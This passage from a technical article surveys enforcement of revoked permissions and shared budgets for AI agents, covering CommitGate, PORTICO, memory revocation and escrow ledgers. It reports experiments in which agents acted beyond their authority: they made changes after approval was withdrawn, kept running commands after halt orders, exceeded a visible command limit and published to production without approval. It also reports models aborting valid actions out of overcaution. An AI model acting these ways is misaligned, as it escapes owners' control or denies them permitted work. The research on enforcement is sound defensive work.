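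To enforce this, each service signs its statement together with an identifier for the justification it belongs to, and the check rejects statements whose identifiers don't match. A simpler solution is to write the ticket version into the approval. The identifiers are useful when the approval service can't confirm every fact, for example because another service tracks the tests.

Pooling appears in none of the 17 advisories, only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed. In one case, built on LangChain, the software rejected the mixed justification but applied the change once Santos-Grueiro removed the identifier check.

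### When two services share the decision

CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation of the rule, checks for a complete justification before a request reaches the enforcement point. Trusted software collects the signed statements directly from the services responsible for the facts. The agent can name a justification, but it can't write or alter the statements in it. Someone may withdraw the approval just after CommitGate's check, so the enforcement point has to check again in the same atomic step that produces the effect.

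This is easy if one service holds both the approval and the record, because it can lock both while it checks and writes. If they belong to different services, the ticket service can't stop the approval from changing during its own write. CommitGate then uses a reservation:

1. The approval service checks that the justification still holds. It issues a reservation that names the approval, the exact effect and the ticket version, with an expiry time and a single-use number.
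2. The ticket service checks that the reservation matches the request, hasn't expired and names the current version of the ticket.
3. In the same atomic step, the ticket service makes the change and marks the number as used, so it will refuse a second attempt.

The approval service refuses to issue a reservation if the owner has already withdrawn the approval. Once issued, a reservation works until it expires, even if the owner then withdraws the approval. In one scripted test, the owner withdrew the approval at tick 11, and the reservation was due to expire at tick 12. The ticket service would still have accepted the reservation at tick 12 and refused it only at tick 13.

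If the reservation lasts *τ* seconds and each clock is within *ε* seconds of the true time, the ticket service can accept the reservation for at most *τ* + 2*ε* seconds after it was issued. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to 5 milliseconds, the limit is 1.01 seconds. For an immediate stop, the owner needs either reservations that can be revoked or a commit in which both services take part.

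*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a system whose final service checks for revocation even after it has received a permit. This closes CommitGate's gap as long as the final service has current revocation data. But when Santos-Grueiro ran CONTINUITY's published code, it accepted a permit that CommitGate would refuse, one for version 7 of a ticket that had moved to version 8.

Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, set out when a withdrawal comes too late to stop a request to an outside provider. If the provider checks the authority and carries out the effect in one transaction, a withdrawal can stop the effect until that transaction commits. Otherwise, the withdrawal must arrive before the agent's system records the request as submitted. A later withdrawal blocks further requests but doesn't cancel that one.

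Human review makes the gap much longer. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of a 10-credit limit. One agent asks a person to approve a transfer of 1 credit, and while the person is deciding, another agent spends the last credit. If the person says yes, the approval is stale because the transfer would now exceed the limit. The system can reserve the credit during the review, so that other agents can't spend it, or it can check the limit again afterwards, in which case it may then refuse a transfer that the person has just approved.

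### Tests of CommitGate

Santos-Grueiro compared several defences in 300 runs with separate approval and ticket services. Checking the ticket version allowed the change whenever someone had withdrawn only the approval. Rereading both services before the write caught earlier withdrawals but missed those that came after the reread. The reservation blocked the change in both cases and still allowed changes that a second approval covered. Every withdrawal came before the approval service issued the reservation, so these runs didn't test the period when a reservation can outlive its approval.

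Another test used LangChain's approval feature, which pauses the agent until a person answers. Five models each worked through five cases in which the owner changed the approval or the ticket during the pause, and 23 of the 25 runs reached the pause. Without CommitGate, LangChain applied all 28 writes the models had requested, although none was still authorized. With CommitGate added, the software refused all 28 in matching runs.

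LangChain ran these writes without giving the model another turn, so a more careful model couldn't have prevented them. Some models in the same study usually stopped when they received a timely notice, but a withdrawal can come after the model has read its last input.

The strict policy also refused some harmless writes. It tied each approval to the whole ticket version, so even a change to a field the agent hadn't read invalidated the approval. This caused 16 refusals across the five models. In another case, each model sent two approved writes to the same ticket in one message. The first write changed the version, which invalidated the approval for the second. Narrower approvals would avoid some of these refusals, but someone would have to decide which fields matter.

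CommitGate's first check took an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program that made the same checks and used the same reservations. This difference therefore excludes the time spent on reservations. The complete path through both services took 47 to 57 milliseconds.

A reservation has to last long enough for a worker to use it, but a longer lifetime also lets a withdrawn approval work for longer. When sixteen workers ran inside one program, they took a median of 342 milliseconds to use a reservation after receiving it, so almost no reservation with a 100-millisecond lifetime was used in time. Running each worker as a separate program cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and over 95% of writes to separate tickets then succeeded. A longer lifetime doesn't help when workers try to change the same ticket. One of the sixteen succeeded, and the other fifteen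 failed because their reservations were for an old version.

### What the guarantee depends on

Santos-Grueiro proved that every effect accepted under this design has a complete, valid justification, and used the program Lean to check the proofs. The proofs assume an atomic final check, honest issuers, a complete policy and no way to bypass the enforcement point.

The pooled evidence passes even if an issuer pairs approval 3 with ticket version 8 or gives two justifications the same identifier, and an honest issuer could make either mistake. In the tests with two services, the statement about the ticket used the version the agent had seen instead of the version in the approval record. This did no harm because the tests kept the two versions the same, but in a real service they could differ.

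The policy must be complete because the enforcement point checks only the facts it lists. In *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) tested a similar system on 10,302 proposed actions, 4,403 of which became invalid after the first check. Checking actions only when the agent proposed them let all 4,403 through. A full check at the commit point blocked them all and allowed all 5,899 valid actions.

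Shu then tested the system on 2,560 attacks designed by Zheng and Yang, which cover more kinds of failure. It let through 25% of them, mainly because those attacks exploited facts that its policy didn't cover, such as where a piece of data had come from. Zheng and Yang's own system stopped all the attacks, but they had designed both the system and the attacks.

The policy can also change during a task. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the final check uses the version of the policy in force when the transaction began. This makes decisions easier to reconstruct later, but if the owner tightens the policy halfway through, the action can still go ahead under the old rules. OpenClaw's queue had the same weakness.

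Bindschaedler and colleagues require that only the component making the final check hold the credential for the action, so that an agent cannot bypass the check. They point out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands in a terminal with access to the user's own credentials. An agent blocked by the check could use those credentials to act directly. This may be the hardest condition to meet on an ordinary developer's laptop.

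### Ending a permission when its purpose ends

All these checks depend on someone withdrawing a permission when it is no longer needed, but people often give a coding agent broad access for a whole task and never narrow it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, June 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that removes a temporary permission when the part of the task that needed it is finished.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its tests:

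1. The agent finds that it also needs a second file and requests access. PORTICO checks the request against a list of extensions that the developer wrote in advance.
2. PORTICO gives the agent a handle, a temporary credential for reading and writing that file.
3. The agent edits the file, and the tests pass.
4. PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the options shown to the model.
5. If the agent tries to use the handle again, PORTICO refuses.

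The model can't end or extend a permission by writing that it has finished. PORTICO relies instead on trusted events, such as the result of a test that PORTICO itself started. Once the permission ends, the model may still have the file's name and contents, but it needs a new grant to open the file again.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never removed them. Both completed all ten test runs. When the agent later tried to read a file again with its old permission, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. In a separate test, PORTICO blocked all six forbidden writes, while the other version carried them all out.

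These results follow almost directly from the design, since the two systems differed only in whether they removed permissions. They show that PORTICO's permission removal works, but not how often an agent would misuse a leftover permission.

Agents left more work unfinished with PORTICO. In a larger set of coding tasks, they completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO, compared with 180 with a fixed list of allowed tools and files. However, about 8% of the runs with the fixed list went outside the permitted scope, while none did with PORTICO. In separate tests on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 with the version that never removed permissions. Some of the failures with PORTICO occurred because a permission ended too early or the agent didn't ask for a new one.

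PORTICO handled one request at a time in these tests. With several agents running, it could approve a write just before another agent's test result ended the permission, and the write would go ahead without authority. Santos-Grueiro notes that a concurrent version must either put such events in a strict order or check the handle again immediately before the write takes effect.

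## How models behave when permission is withdrawn during a task

CommitGate and PORTICO stop an agent from the outside, whatever its model outputs. A simpler approach would be to tell the model the rule and rely on it to stop when its permission ends. Santos-Grueiro tested this with three commercial models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5) and two that anyone can download (Gemma 4 31B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B).

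### Five models that knew the rule

Each model did 18 tasks that required a lasting change on a test service. The model's standing instructions allowed the change only while the owner's approval and the conditions it depended on still held. As soon as the model's first preparation or write returned, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions, such as the version of a record. The model then either received no signal, received a notice of the change along with the result of its preparation, or had a status tool it could query at any time.

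Each task ran with two different changes, which gives 36 runs per model in each condition. The table counts runs in which the agent finished the task by making an unauthorized change. Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's interface blocked some of the requests under its cybersecurity rules.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Queried status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
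| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

The high counts without a signal are partly due to the design. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent's ordinary tools couldn't reveal the change, so any agent that finished the task did so without permission. The other 14 runs are better evidence of how the models behave, because rereading the facts would have shown the change. GPT still made the unauthorized change in 8 of them, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable did so in 6 of its 11 answered runs.

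Notices worked well for the three commercial models. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice happened because it sent the preparation and the write together, before the notice could arrive. Santos-Grueiro also compared pairs of runs that were identical until the notice, and unauthorized completions fell for every model. Even so, zero failures in 36 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

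Sonnet's results show that a model can reliably obey a notice that its permission has been withdrawn and still not check for withdrawal on its own. Sonnet never finished a task without authority after a notice, but it did so in 22 runs when it had to query the status itself, which only GPT did routinely.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss cases where an agent acts after its permission is withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a common test for agents that use tools, and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet still made the change in all 12 of their runs. The benchmark's scorer gave every run full marks because it checks only the final database.

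Models can also stop too readily. In another test, they saw whether a required fact was still valid and then had to commit or abort, with no chance to check again. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 actions that carried a warning. GPT committed only 4 of these, but it also aborted all 54 actions that had nothing wrong with them. Sonnet committed none of the actions with warnings and aborted 32 of the 54 valid ones. The option to go ahead was called `safe_commit`, which may have influenced their choices.

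Santos-Grueiro chose when to withdraw permission and ran each task once per condition. The counts therefore show what happens when permission ends mid-task, but they don't measure how often that occurs. Notice of the withdrawal also always arrived promptly, with a result the agent was about to read.

### Agents that read a notice and carried on

An agent that hasn't been told what a notice means may ignore it. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, ordered agents to halt while they were checking a server's health. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, stopped in none of 40 runs. They never mentioned the order when it came at the end of a command's output. They acknowledged it every time when it came as a message in the conversation, but still ran about 2.5 more commands on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the order came in a command's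 output.

In a further test with six models, agents stopped by themselves in 28 of 120 runs, and Gemini accounted for 20 of those 28. When the surrounding software watched for the order to stop and ended the agent's loop, all 120 runs stopped.

These agents had no instructions about stopping, and their remaining commands only read information or ran on a mock service. That may explain why they did much worse than the commercial models in Santos-Grueiro's study, which had been told that going ahead would break a rule. An owner who wants to rely on notices should therefore explain them to the agent beforehand and test the particular model.

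### What agents did after a refusal

A refusal protects the service, but the agent may look for another way to finish. Santos-Grueiro tested this with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each model had to fix an old bug in Requests, a widely used Python library, then test the fix and publish it to production. Under the release instructions, an agent that lost its approval for production should instead publish to staging, a separate test environment with its own approval.

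The owner silently withdrew the production approval after the agent had read it. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each made four attempts against each of two versions of the publication service. The version that checked only the files published all 12 changes to production. The version that also checked the approval refused to publish any to production, and the agents then published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in the other one. No agent had queried the approval's status before first trying to publish.

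The code passed its tests in all of these runs, including the 12 unauthorized publications, so passing the tests didn't show that an agent had permission to publish. The results on refusals are encouraging, but the instructions had told the agents where to go next, so the results don't show what an agent would do if the only remaining route were forbidden. Qwen and Gemma add little evidence, because they published anything in only 2 of 32 runs and mostly failed for other reasons.

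### Old policies in an agent's memory

Agents that work for a long time often keep notes in a memory system, a database that stores facts and returns those that match a question. Many such systems use soft revocation. When a new fact contradicts an old one, the system marks the old fact invalid but keeps it, so people can later see what was true at a given time. The agent can still act on the old fact unless something checks for the mark when the agent reads from memory.

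Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems. Each held a revoked policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let personal data go to outside vendors and the new one forbade it. An agent asked the memory an ordinary question, read the facts it returned, and chose a safe or an unsafe action. No system enforced revocation in every case, and they failed in three ways:

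- **The system never recorded the revocation.** When cognee, langmem and mem0 took in the policies as plain text, they stored both and marked neither as revoked in any of the nine scenarios.
- **It recorded the revocation but hid it.** Zep marked some old policies but left the marks out of its answers, so an application couldn't filter by them.
- **It showed the mark but didn't act on it.** Graphiti returned revoked policies by default. So did mem0 when the researchers turned off a filter that is normally on.

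Shen and colleagues measured the harm by writing correctly marked policies into Graphiti and into mem0 with its filter off. Both systems returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it above its replacement. Agents then took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43%. Rates for the nine models ranged from 15% to 60%, and more capable models did no better as a group. The models received only the text of the two policies, which didn't show which one was current. An instruction to disregard outdated facts therefore reduced the rate only to 37%. Removing marked records before the agent read them reduced it to zero.

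The 43% applies to systems set up to return the revoked policy. When the systems took in plain text instead, the rate was about 5% for cognee, 10% for Graphiti and 45% for Zep. Explicit safety rules in the prompt seemed to help. Agents took the unsafe action in 13% of trials with such a rule and 81% without one, but the two sets of trials used different scenarios.

Shen and colleagues propose a guard between the agent and its memory. The guard withholds facts that the system has marked as revoked, then looks for conflicting pairs and withholds the older fact in each. If it can't determine which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version guessed which fact was older from the order of the results. On one system, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%.

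With marked records, the guard withheld all 18 revoked facts that Graphiti returned and all 12 from mem0, and it withheld no current facts. On Zep it withheld only 4 of 14 revoked facts, and unsafe actions fell only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials. When the systems had taken in plain text instead, the guard also withheld 22 of 132 current facts, so it can keep a valid permission from an agent.

Filtering out the old policy may come too late if an agent has already acted on it. In a test on Graphiti, the researchers saved an agent's unsafe decision as a new record. Nothing marked it as invalid, so the filter let it through, and the next agent took the unsafe action in 72% of runs. When Graphiti processed the decision in its usual way, it seldom kept the decision as a current record, and the next agent took the unsafe action in 7.5% of runs.

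Shared memory also weakens review by a second agent. When one agent had taken the unsafe action, a reviewer that read the same unfiltered memory also chose it in 341 of 354 runs. If the three purchasing workers share a memory that still contains a withdrawn permission, having one check another's order may add little protection.

### What an agent's own notes have to keep

Many agents also write their own notes, and these can include permissions that nobody gave. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, give the example of a buyer who may spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee. The approver later narrows this to lunches. A purchasing record then lists the vendor under "lunches and reception refreshments", and the agent copies that description into its notes as if it were the permission. A later $6,000 order for refreshments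 goes through. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) examines a related fault, in which a statement stays in the notes but the record of who made it is lost.

Cerruti and colleagues had one model write notes about changing permissions and another act on the notes alone. When the writer updated structured notes a little at a time, the second model carried out an average of 28% of unauthorized requests. When the writer saw the whole history at once, the figure was under 1%. If the notes wrongly showed a request as authorized, the second model carried it out 99% of the time. Rebuilding the notes regularly from the full history reduced unauthorized actions to about 4%, though later updates could bring the errors back.

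Notes that correctly list who has access today may not be enough to determine who still has it after a permission is revoked. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, show this with an agent that plans to export data. An organization lets a manager export the data, and the manager passes that permission to the agent. In one case, the organization has also given the agent its own permission. In the other, the agent's permission depends entirely on the manager's. If the organization then revokes the manager's permission, the agent may still export the data in the first case but not in the second. A note saying "the agent may export data" is true in both cases before the revocation, so it doesn't show whether the agent may still export the data afterwards.

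The notes therefore have to record who gave each permission to whom. Suppose the organization gives a permission to A, who passes it to B, who passes it to C. There could also be direct grants from the organization to B, from the organization to C, and from A to C. The same people have access today whichever of these three grants exist, but each one could affect who keeps access after a later revocation. The notes therefore have to distinguish 2³ = 8 situations. With *N* people or agents in the chain below the organization, there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible extra grants, and exact notes need at least one bit for each. That is only 190 bits for 20 agents, so the difficulty is keeping the notes correct.

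Choi and colleagues tested this with two open models, Qwen3.6 and a smaller version of Gemma 4 than the one in Santos-Grueiro's study. Each model read 64 events in batches of eight and rewrote its notes after every batch, without being told what question would follow. The organization then revoked a grant, and the model was asked whether an action was still allowed. The test used 96 pairs of histories with opposite answers, and a pair counted as correct only if the model answered both correctly.

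| Information given to the model | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | 57 of 96 | 61 of 96 |
| The full history | 90 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
| An exact ledger of grants before the revocation | 94 of 96 | 88 of 96 |

The exact ledger always fitted within the notes' size limit, so lack of space doesn't explain the gap. The prompts differed slightly, describing the ledger as complete and the notes as possibly incomplete. Expired permissions caused the most trouble. On those pairs, Qwen got 14 of 32 right from its notes and all 32 from the ledger.

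Some of the errors came from reading the notes rather than writing them. For 30 of Gemma's 32 expiry pairs, a simple program could answer every test question correctly by applying the rules to the notes. Gemma got only 15 of those 30 pairs right.

An agent can avoid this problem by looking up the current permission, but it may not do so. In another test, Qwen3.6 could call a tool that returned the correct decision. With its reasoning mode on, it used the tool in only 24 of 64 cases and answered all 24 correctly. A later version of the test added a separate step for deciding whether to check, and the model chose to check in 58 of 64 cases.

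Choi and colleagues also ran Qwen3.6 with and without a final check against the true ledger. It attempted eight unauthorized actions in each set of 128 cases, and all of them took effect without the check but none with it. The model judged no better with the check and got no pairs right in either set.

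## Parallel agents overspending a shared budget

Agents that share a budget can overspend it together even when each agent's permission is genuine and current and each purchase is within the limit. The three purchasing workers spent a total of $600 this way after each read the same $500 balance. A better check on each purchase doesn't fix this, because the fault lies in how the agents share the limit.

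### Why separate checks can't protect a shared limit

Suppose two agents share an unspent budget of 10 credits, and each wants to spend 6. Each finds 10 credits available, correctly concludes that 6 is within the limit, and spends it, bringing the total to 12. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves that, in general, if two or more agents share a budget and each checks only its own spending, two of them can each make a valid purchase from the same starting point and together exceed the limit.

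To prevent overspending, the system has to count one purchase against the budget before allowing the other. More checks of the same kind don't help, because each would still compare 6 with 10, even if an agent checked twice or asked another agent to review its purchase.

Database researchers have an exact test for when this is necessary. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, call it invariant confluence. An invariant is a rule that must always hold, such as "total spending is at most 10". The test has three steps:

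1. Start from data that satisfy the rule.
2. Let two copies of the data change separately, as long as each copy still satisfies the rule.
3. Combine the changes and see whether the result satisfies the rule.

Agents can update separate copies of a budget without coordinating if combining copies that each obey the budget's rules always gives a result that obeys them too. Spending under an upper limit fails this test, because two copies that each record 6 credits spent can both be within the limit while their combined total of 12 exceeds it. Refunds pass because they only lower the total.

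Bailis and colleagues prove that when operations fail this test, a system needs coordination to keep the rule while answering every request and bringing its copies into agreement. The proof uses a case where the connection between the copies is broken. If one side spends 6 credits, the other has no record of it, so a system that lets both sides spend will sometimes break the limit. The owner can avoid this by coordinating each purchase, or by dividing the budget beforehand so that the agents no longer share it.

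Reconciling the copies of the balance afterwards doesn't undo the overspending and can hide it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes two disconnected branches that each show one credit left. Each spends it and records a balance of zero. When they reconnect, their balances match, which looks correct, although they have spent two credits.

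### Showing agents the running total

Heng tested whether agents would keep to a shared limit if they could see how much of it was left. A planner, an executor and a verifier, all using OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, worked on a task from TeamBench, a benchmark for teams of agents. The whole team could run 20 commands. Each arrangement had five runs:

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
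| Team that could see the live count | 4 of 5 |
| Software that refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed shares of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 |

The ordinary teams ran between 57 and 72 commands. Showing the count cut the median from 70 to 29. When the software enforced the limit, every run executed exactly 20 commands, and the software refused between 1 and 32 attempts per run.

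A race condition explains little of this overspending. If three agents each run one command at a time and check the count before each command, they can exceed the limit by at most two. The median excess was nine, so the agents probably mostly saw that the budget was used up and kept going. The experiment is better evidence that limits need enforcement than that simultaneous checks fail, and it covers only one model and one task.

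Enforcement also has to count the same actions that the budget limits. In an earlier set of runs, Heng's guard counted entries in an internal record, but the limit applied to shell commands. The guard made no difference, and teams ran between 22 and 67 commands.

### Sixty-three reported overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed budget overruns from 21 agent projects, reported between 2023 and 2026. Khan chose GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars that offered a cost or token limit, or that had a complaint about runaway spending, then searched their public issue trackers for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". The search produced 167 candidates, and Khan kept 110: the 63 overruns, 28 gaps that maintainers had acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature, and 5 borderline cases.

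The largest reported loss was about €2,000, from a single user. A Claude Code user reported spending $235 in four days. Not every report gave an amount.

A second person classified the reports independently, and the two raters' agreement was 0.837 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This doesn't confirm the exact count of 63, because the raters were sorting reports into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainer statements and feature requests, and the count comes from a separate grouping by Khan. Agreement on the causes of the overruns was only 0.44.

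The catalogue shows that overruns happen in many projects, but not how common they are, because Khan looked for projects with signs of the problem. It also covers only public reports in English and leaves out closed products such as Cursor. In another sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without cost-related keywords, Khan found likely cases in 12, though only one person classified them.

Most entries do not involve agents working in parallel. Of the 110, Khan attributes 27 to retry loops, 22 to problems with seeing or tracking costs, 13 to ever-growing context, and 12 to frameworks with no budget limit. Only 11 concern an agent that delegates to several others. Some of those 11 may be feature requests or acknowledged gaps rather than confirmed overruns, since the full list includes all three. The raters also found it hard to distinguish delegation from retry loops.

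A working counter with a hard limit will stop a single agent stuck in a loop, because the agent spends one call at a time. Parallel agents can exceed that same limit, so their overspending needs a different fix.

Some budget tools let even a single agent overspend because they compare spending with the limit only after a call returns. Khan tested two such tools, a callback in the style of AgentGuard and the budget feature of the LiteLLM proxy, and both exceeded the limit in all 30 runs. With 20 sub-agents waiting for replies at once, as many as 20 calls could finish after the money had run out.

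Payment services have a similar weakness. ATXP, a payment gateway for agents, refuses requests once an agent's wallet is empty, but Khan notes that it can't stop a request already in progress from overspending. The catalogue mainly covers the cost of running agents rather than the things they buy, so it is little guide to how often agents exceed purchase limits.

### Three workers and one counter

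To isolate the race, Khan had three workers call Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time under one budget. The amounts are tiny, so it is easiest to count in units of a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, and the shared limit was 60. In the unprotected version, each worker followed these steps:

1. It checked that an estimated cost of 31 units fitted within the remaining budget.
2. It sent its request and waited for the model.
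3. It recorded the actual cost when the reply arrived.

All three workers checked before any of them had recorded a cost. They all went ahead and spent 69 units. Khan compared this with four protected versions, running each one 30 times:

| Version | Limit | Workers that ran | Units spent | Trials over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
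| Rust budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The last version used a shorter prompt that cost one unit, so its spending isn't comparable with the rest.

The locked versions check the budget and reserve the estimated cost in one atomic step. They release the lock before calling the model, so other workers don't have to wait for the reply. When the reply arrives, the worker returns any unspent part of the reservation to the budget.

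The 30 trials of each version were almost identical because Khan set the model to give the most predictable output. They show how the race works but don't measure how often it occurs in practice. The unprotected counter overspent only when the limit was below 69 units, the total used by all three calls. A developer could run the same faulty code for months under a high limit and first notice the problem after adding another worker.

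The protected versions also blocked calls that the budget could have covered. Two calls would have used 46 units, but reserving 31 for each came to 62, so the locked counter admitted only one worker. Once that call had finished, 37 units were left, enough for a refused worker to succeed by retrying. At the same limit, the three-way split let no workers run, because each had 20 units and needed to reserve 31.

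### A budget that programs can't copy

The split versions rely on ownership, a feature of the programming language Rust. It lets a developer define a budget as an affine value, which a program can use at most once. Spending from the budget uses up the old value and returns a new one with the remainder. Splitting it uses up the original and returns two smaller budgets. The program can move a budget to a worker but can't keep a copy.

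Khan wrote three faulty programs to test this. One gave the same budget to two workers, another tried to copy it, and the third used the original after splitting it. The Rust compiler rejected all three before they could run.

A correctly locked counter prevented overspending just as well. Ownership adds protection against forgetting the lock. If a developer leaves the lock out in Python, the program still runs and may seem to work, while the equivalent mistake with an affine budget stops the program from compiling. This protection doesn't help a single agent, and a four-line Python counter matched the Rust version in Khan's single-agent test.

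Python projects dominate the catalogue, and their developers would have to rewrite code in Rust to get this protection. The compiler also can't enforce this across processes or machines, so agents spread across several servers still need a shared service to divide the money. The program must still check that the amounts are right, using ordinary arithmetic as it runs.

Keeping parallel agents within a shared budget doesn't guarantee that they divide it fairly. Khan added a shared budget of five cents to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, and ran four sub-agents at once. They stayed within the limit, but they drew on the budget first come, first served, and made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls.

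Agent Contracts, a framework by Ye and Tan, instead limits how much a parent agent can delegate. As Zhu and Wang describe it, the children's budgets must add up to no more than the parent's. This would stop the purchasing agent from giving three workers $500 each. But the framework checks usage between actions, so one call can still exceed the budget before anyone knows its cost. In Khan's test, which refused calls that might exceed the limit, Agent Contracts, a locked Python counter and the Rust version all stayed within it.

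### Why reservations exceed actual costs

The price of a model call depends partly on the length of the reply, which isn't known beforehand. To stay within a spending limit, software has to reserve enough for an expensive reply. Khan's default method estimates the length of the input from its size in bytes, applies a safety margin, and assumes that the model will produce the longest reply allowed.

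Across 5,190 calls, this method reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost. The median was 2.5 times, so some very large overestimates raised the average. A method that adjusted its estimates as it ran lowered the median to 2.1. Counting the input with the provider's tokenizer, the program that divides text into billable units, brought reservations close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds per call.

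Large reservations especially limit parallel agents. Suppose a $10 budget pays for calls that cost 10 cents each but reserve 60 cents. The budget could cover 100 calls, but only 16 can run at once. The unused money comes back as calls finish, so at first the main effect is delay. Once the budget is nearly gone, the software may refuse calls that the remaining money would cover. In a test with 40 tasks and a five-cent limit, the software served 22 tasks and refused 18, leaving almost a fifth of the money unspent.

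An estimate can also be too low because providers charge for some models' hidden reasoning, which the usual limit on reply length doesn't cover. The counter also depends on the provider to report usage correctly. When Khan simulated a provider that reported half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the limit. When the provider reported only a fifth, spending averaged 138% over the limit. Comparing the counter with the actual bill after every three calls reduced the average overspend to 23%.

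### One ledger, fixed shares or movable escrow

The simplest way to coordinate is to make every agent use one ledger. A naive ledger would lock the whole balance until each purchase finished. The escrow method, published by the database researcher Patrick O'Neil in 1986, sets aside only the amount a pending purchase might need. With 10 credits, one agent can reserve 6 while it decides. The ledger refuses another agent's request for 6 but can grant a request for 3. If the first agent spends only 5, the remaining credit returns to the balance. The ledger can't safely cancel a reservation just because a reply is late, since the payment may still go through.

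Workers with fixed shares don't need to communicate once the owner has divided the budget, but money can go unspent even when a worker needs it. If the three purchasing workers divide $500 equally, each has $166.67 and none can buy its $200 item. A ledger would allow two of the purchases. Workers that finish early or never start also hold money that others may need.

Movable escrow lets agents transfer unused shares. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) introduces a version called the bounded counter for databases with copies at several sites. Suppose three sites share 30 credits and start with 10 each. A site that has spent 5 and needs 8 more can request 3 from another site, which deducts them from its own share before the first site can use them.

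This is safe even when the sites have out-of-date information about one another. Only the site that holds a credit can spend it or give it away, so each site's records include every credit it has lost. The records may not yet include credits that another site has sent, which can make a site underestimate its share but never overestimate it. Each site must still handle its own spending one request at a time, or two agents at the same site could spend the same credit.

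Balegas and colleagues tested the bounded counter across three Amazon data centres, two in the United States and one in Europe, with 6,000 credits. The bounded counter never exceeded the limit, but an ordinary counter that let the copies differ for a while did, and the excess grew as more clients joined. The better of the bounded counter's two designs added about 2 milliseconds to a typical request, although a site that had run out sometimes had to wait for a transfer. Sites running low requested more credits in the background, which kept these waits rare until the credits were nearly gone.

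Delegation can also cause the same credits to be counted twice. If two agents pass work to the same reviewer and both refer to one allowance of 5 credits, the reviewer may add the two references together and appear to have 10. Zhu and Wang prevent this by tracking which credits each allowance contains and refusing to combine allowances that overlap.

The three arrangements differ most when the network splits and some agents can't reach the others:

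| | One ledger | Fixed shares | Movable escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe if | The ledger checks and reserves atomically, and nobody can bypass it | The shares add up to no more than the limit, and no share is spent twice | The same holds, and the giver deducts a transfer before the receiver can use it |
| Money out of reach | Reservations for purchases in progress | Shares that are idle or too small | Credits at a site that others can't reach |
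| During a network split | Agents that can't reach the ledger must stop | Each agent can spend its own share | Each site can spend what it holds, but sites on opposite sides can't transfer credits |

Zhu and Wang show that agents on both sides of a split can keep spending safely only if each side already has its own exclusive share of the budget. If one undivided credit remains, neither side can tell whether the other has spent it, so any rule that lets both sides spend it will sometimes let them spend it twice.

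Balegas and colleagues note that if a site fails permanently, the others can recover its credits, because the counter records how many each site held. But that record may miss the failed site's last purchases, so recovery is safe only with a full account of what the site spent and a guarantee that it won't come back and spend more.

For most teams of agents, one ledger is probably the best choice. A round trip between data centres in the 2015 test took 80 to 163 milliseconds, much less than the seconds a model may spend on each decision. Escrow is more useful for agents that must keep working while disconnected, or for programs that spend very quickly. In the same test, a central counter that rejected conflicting writes failed on half of all requests with 100 clients and on 90% with 200.

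## Lost replies, retries and actions carried out twice

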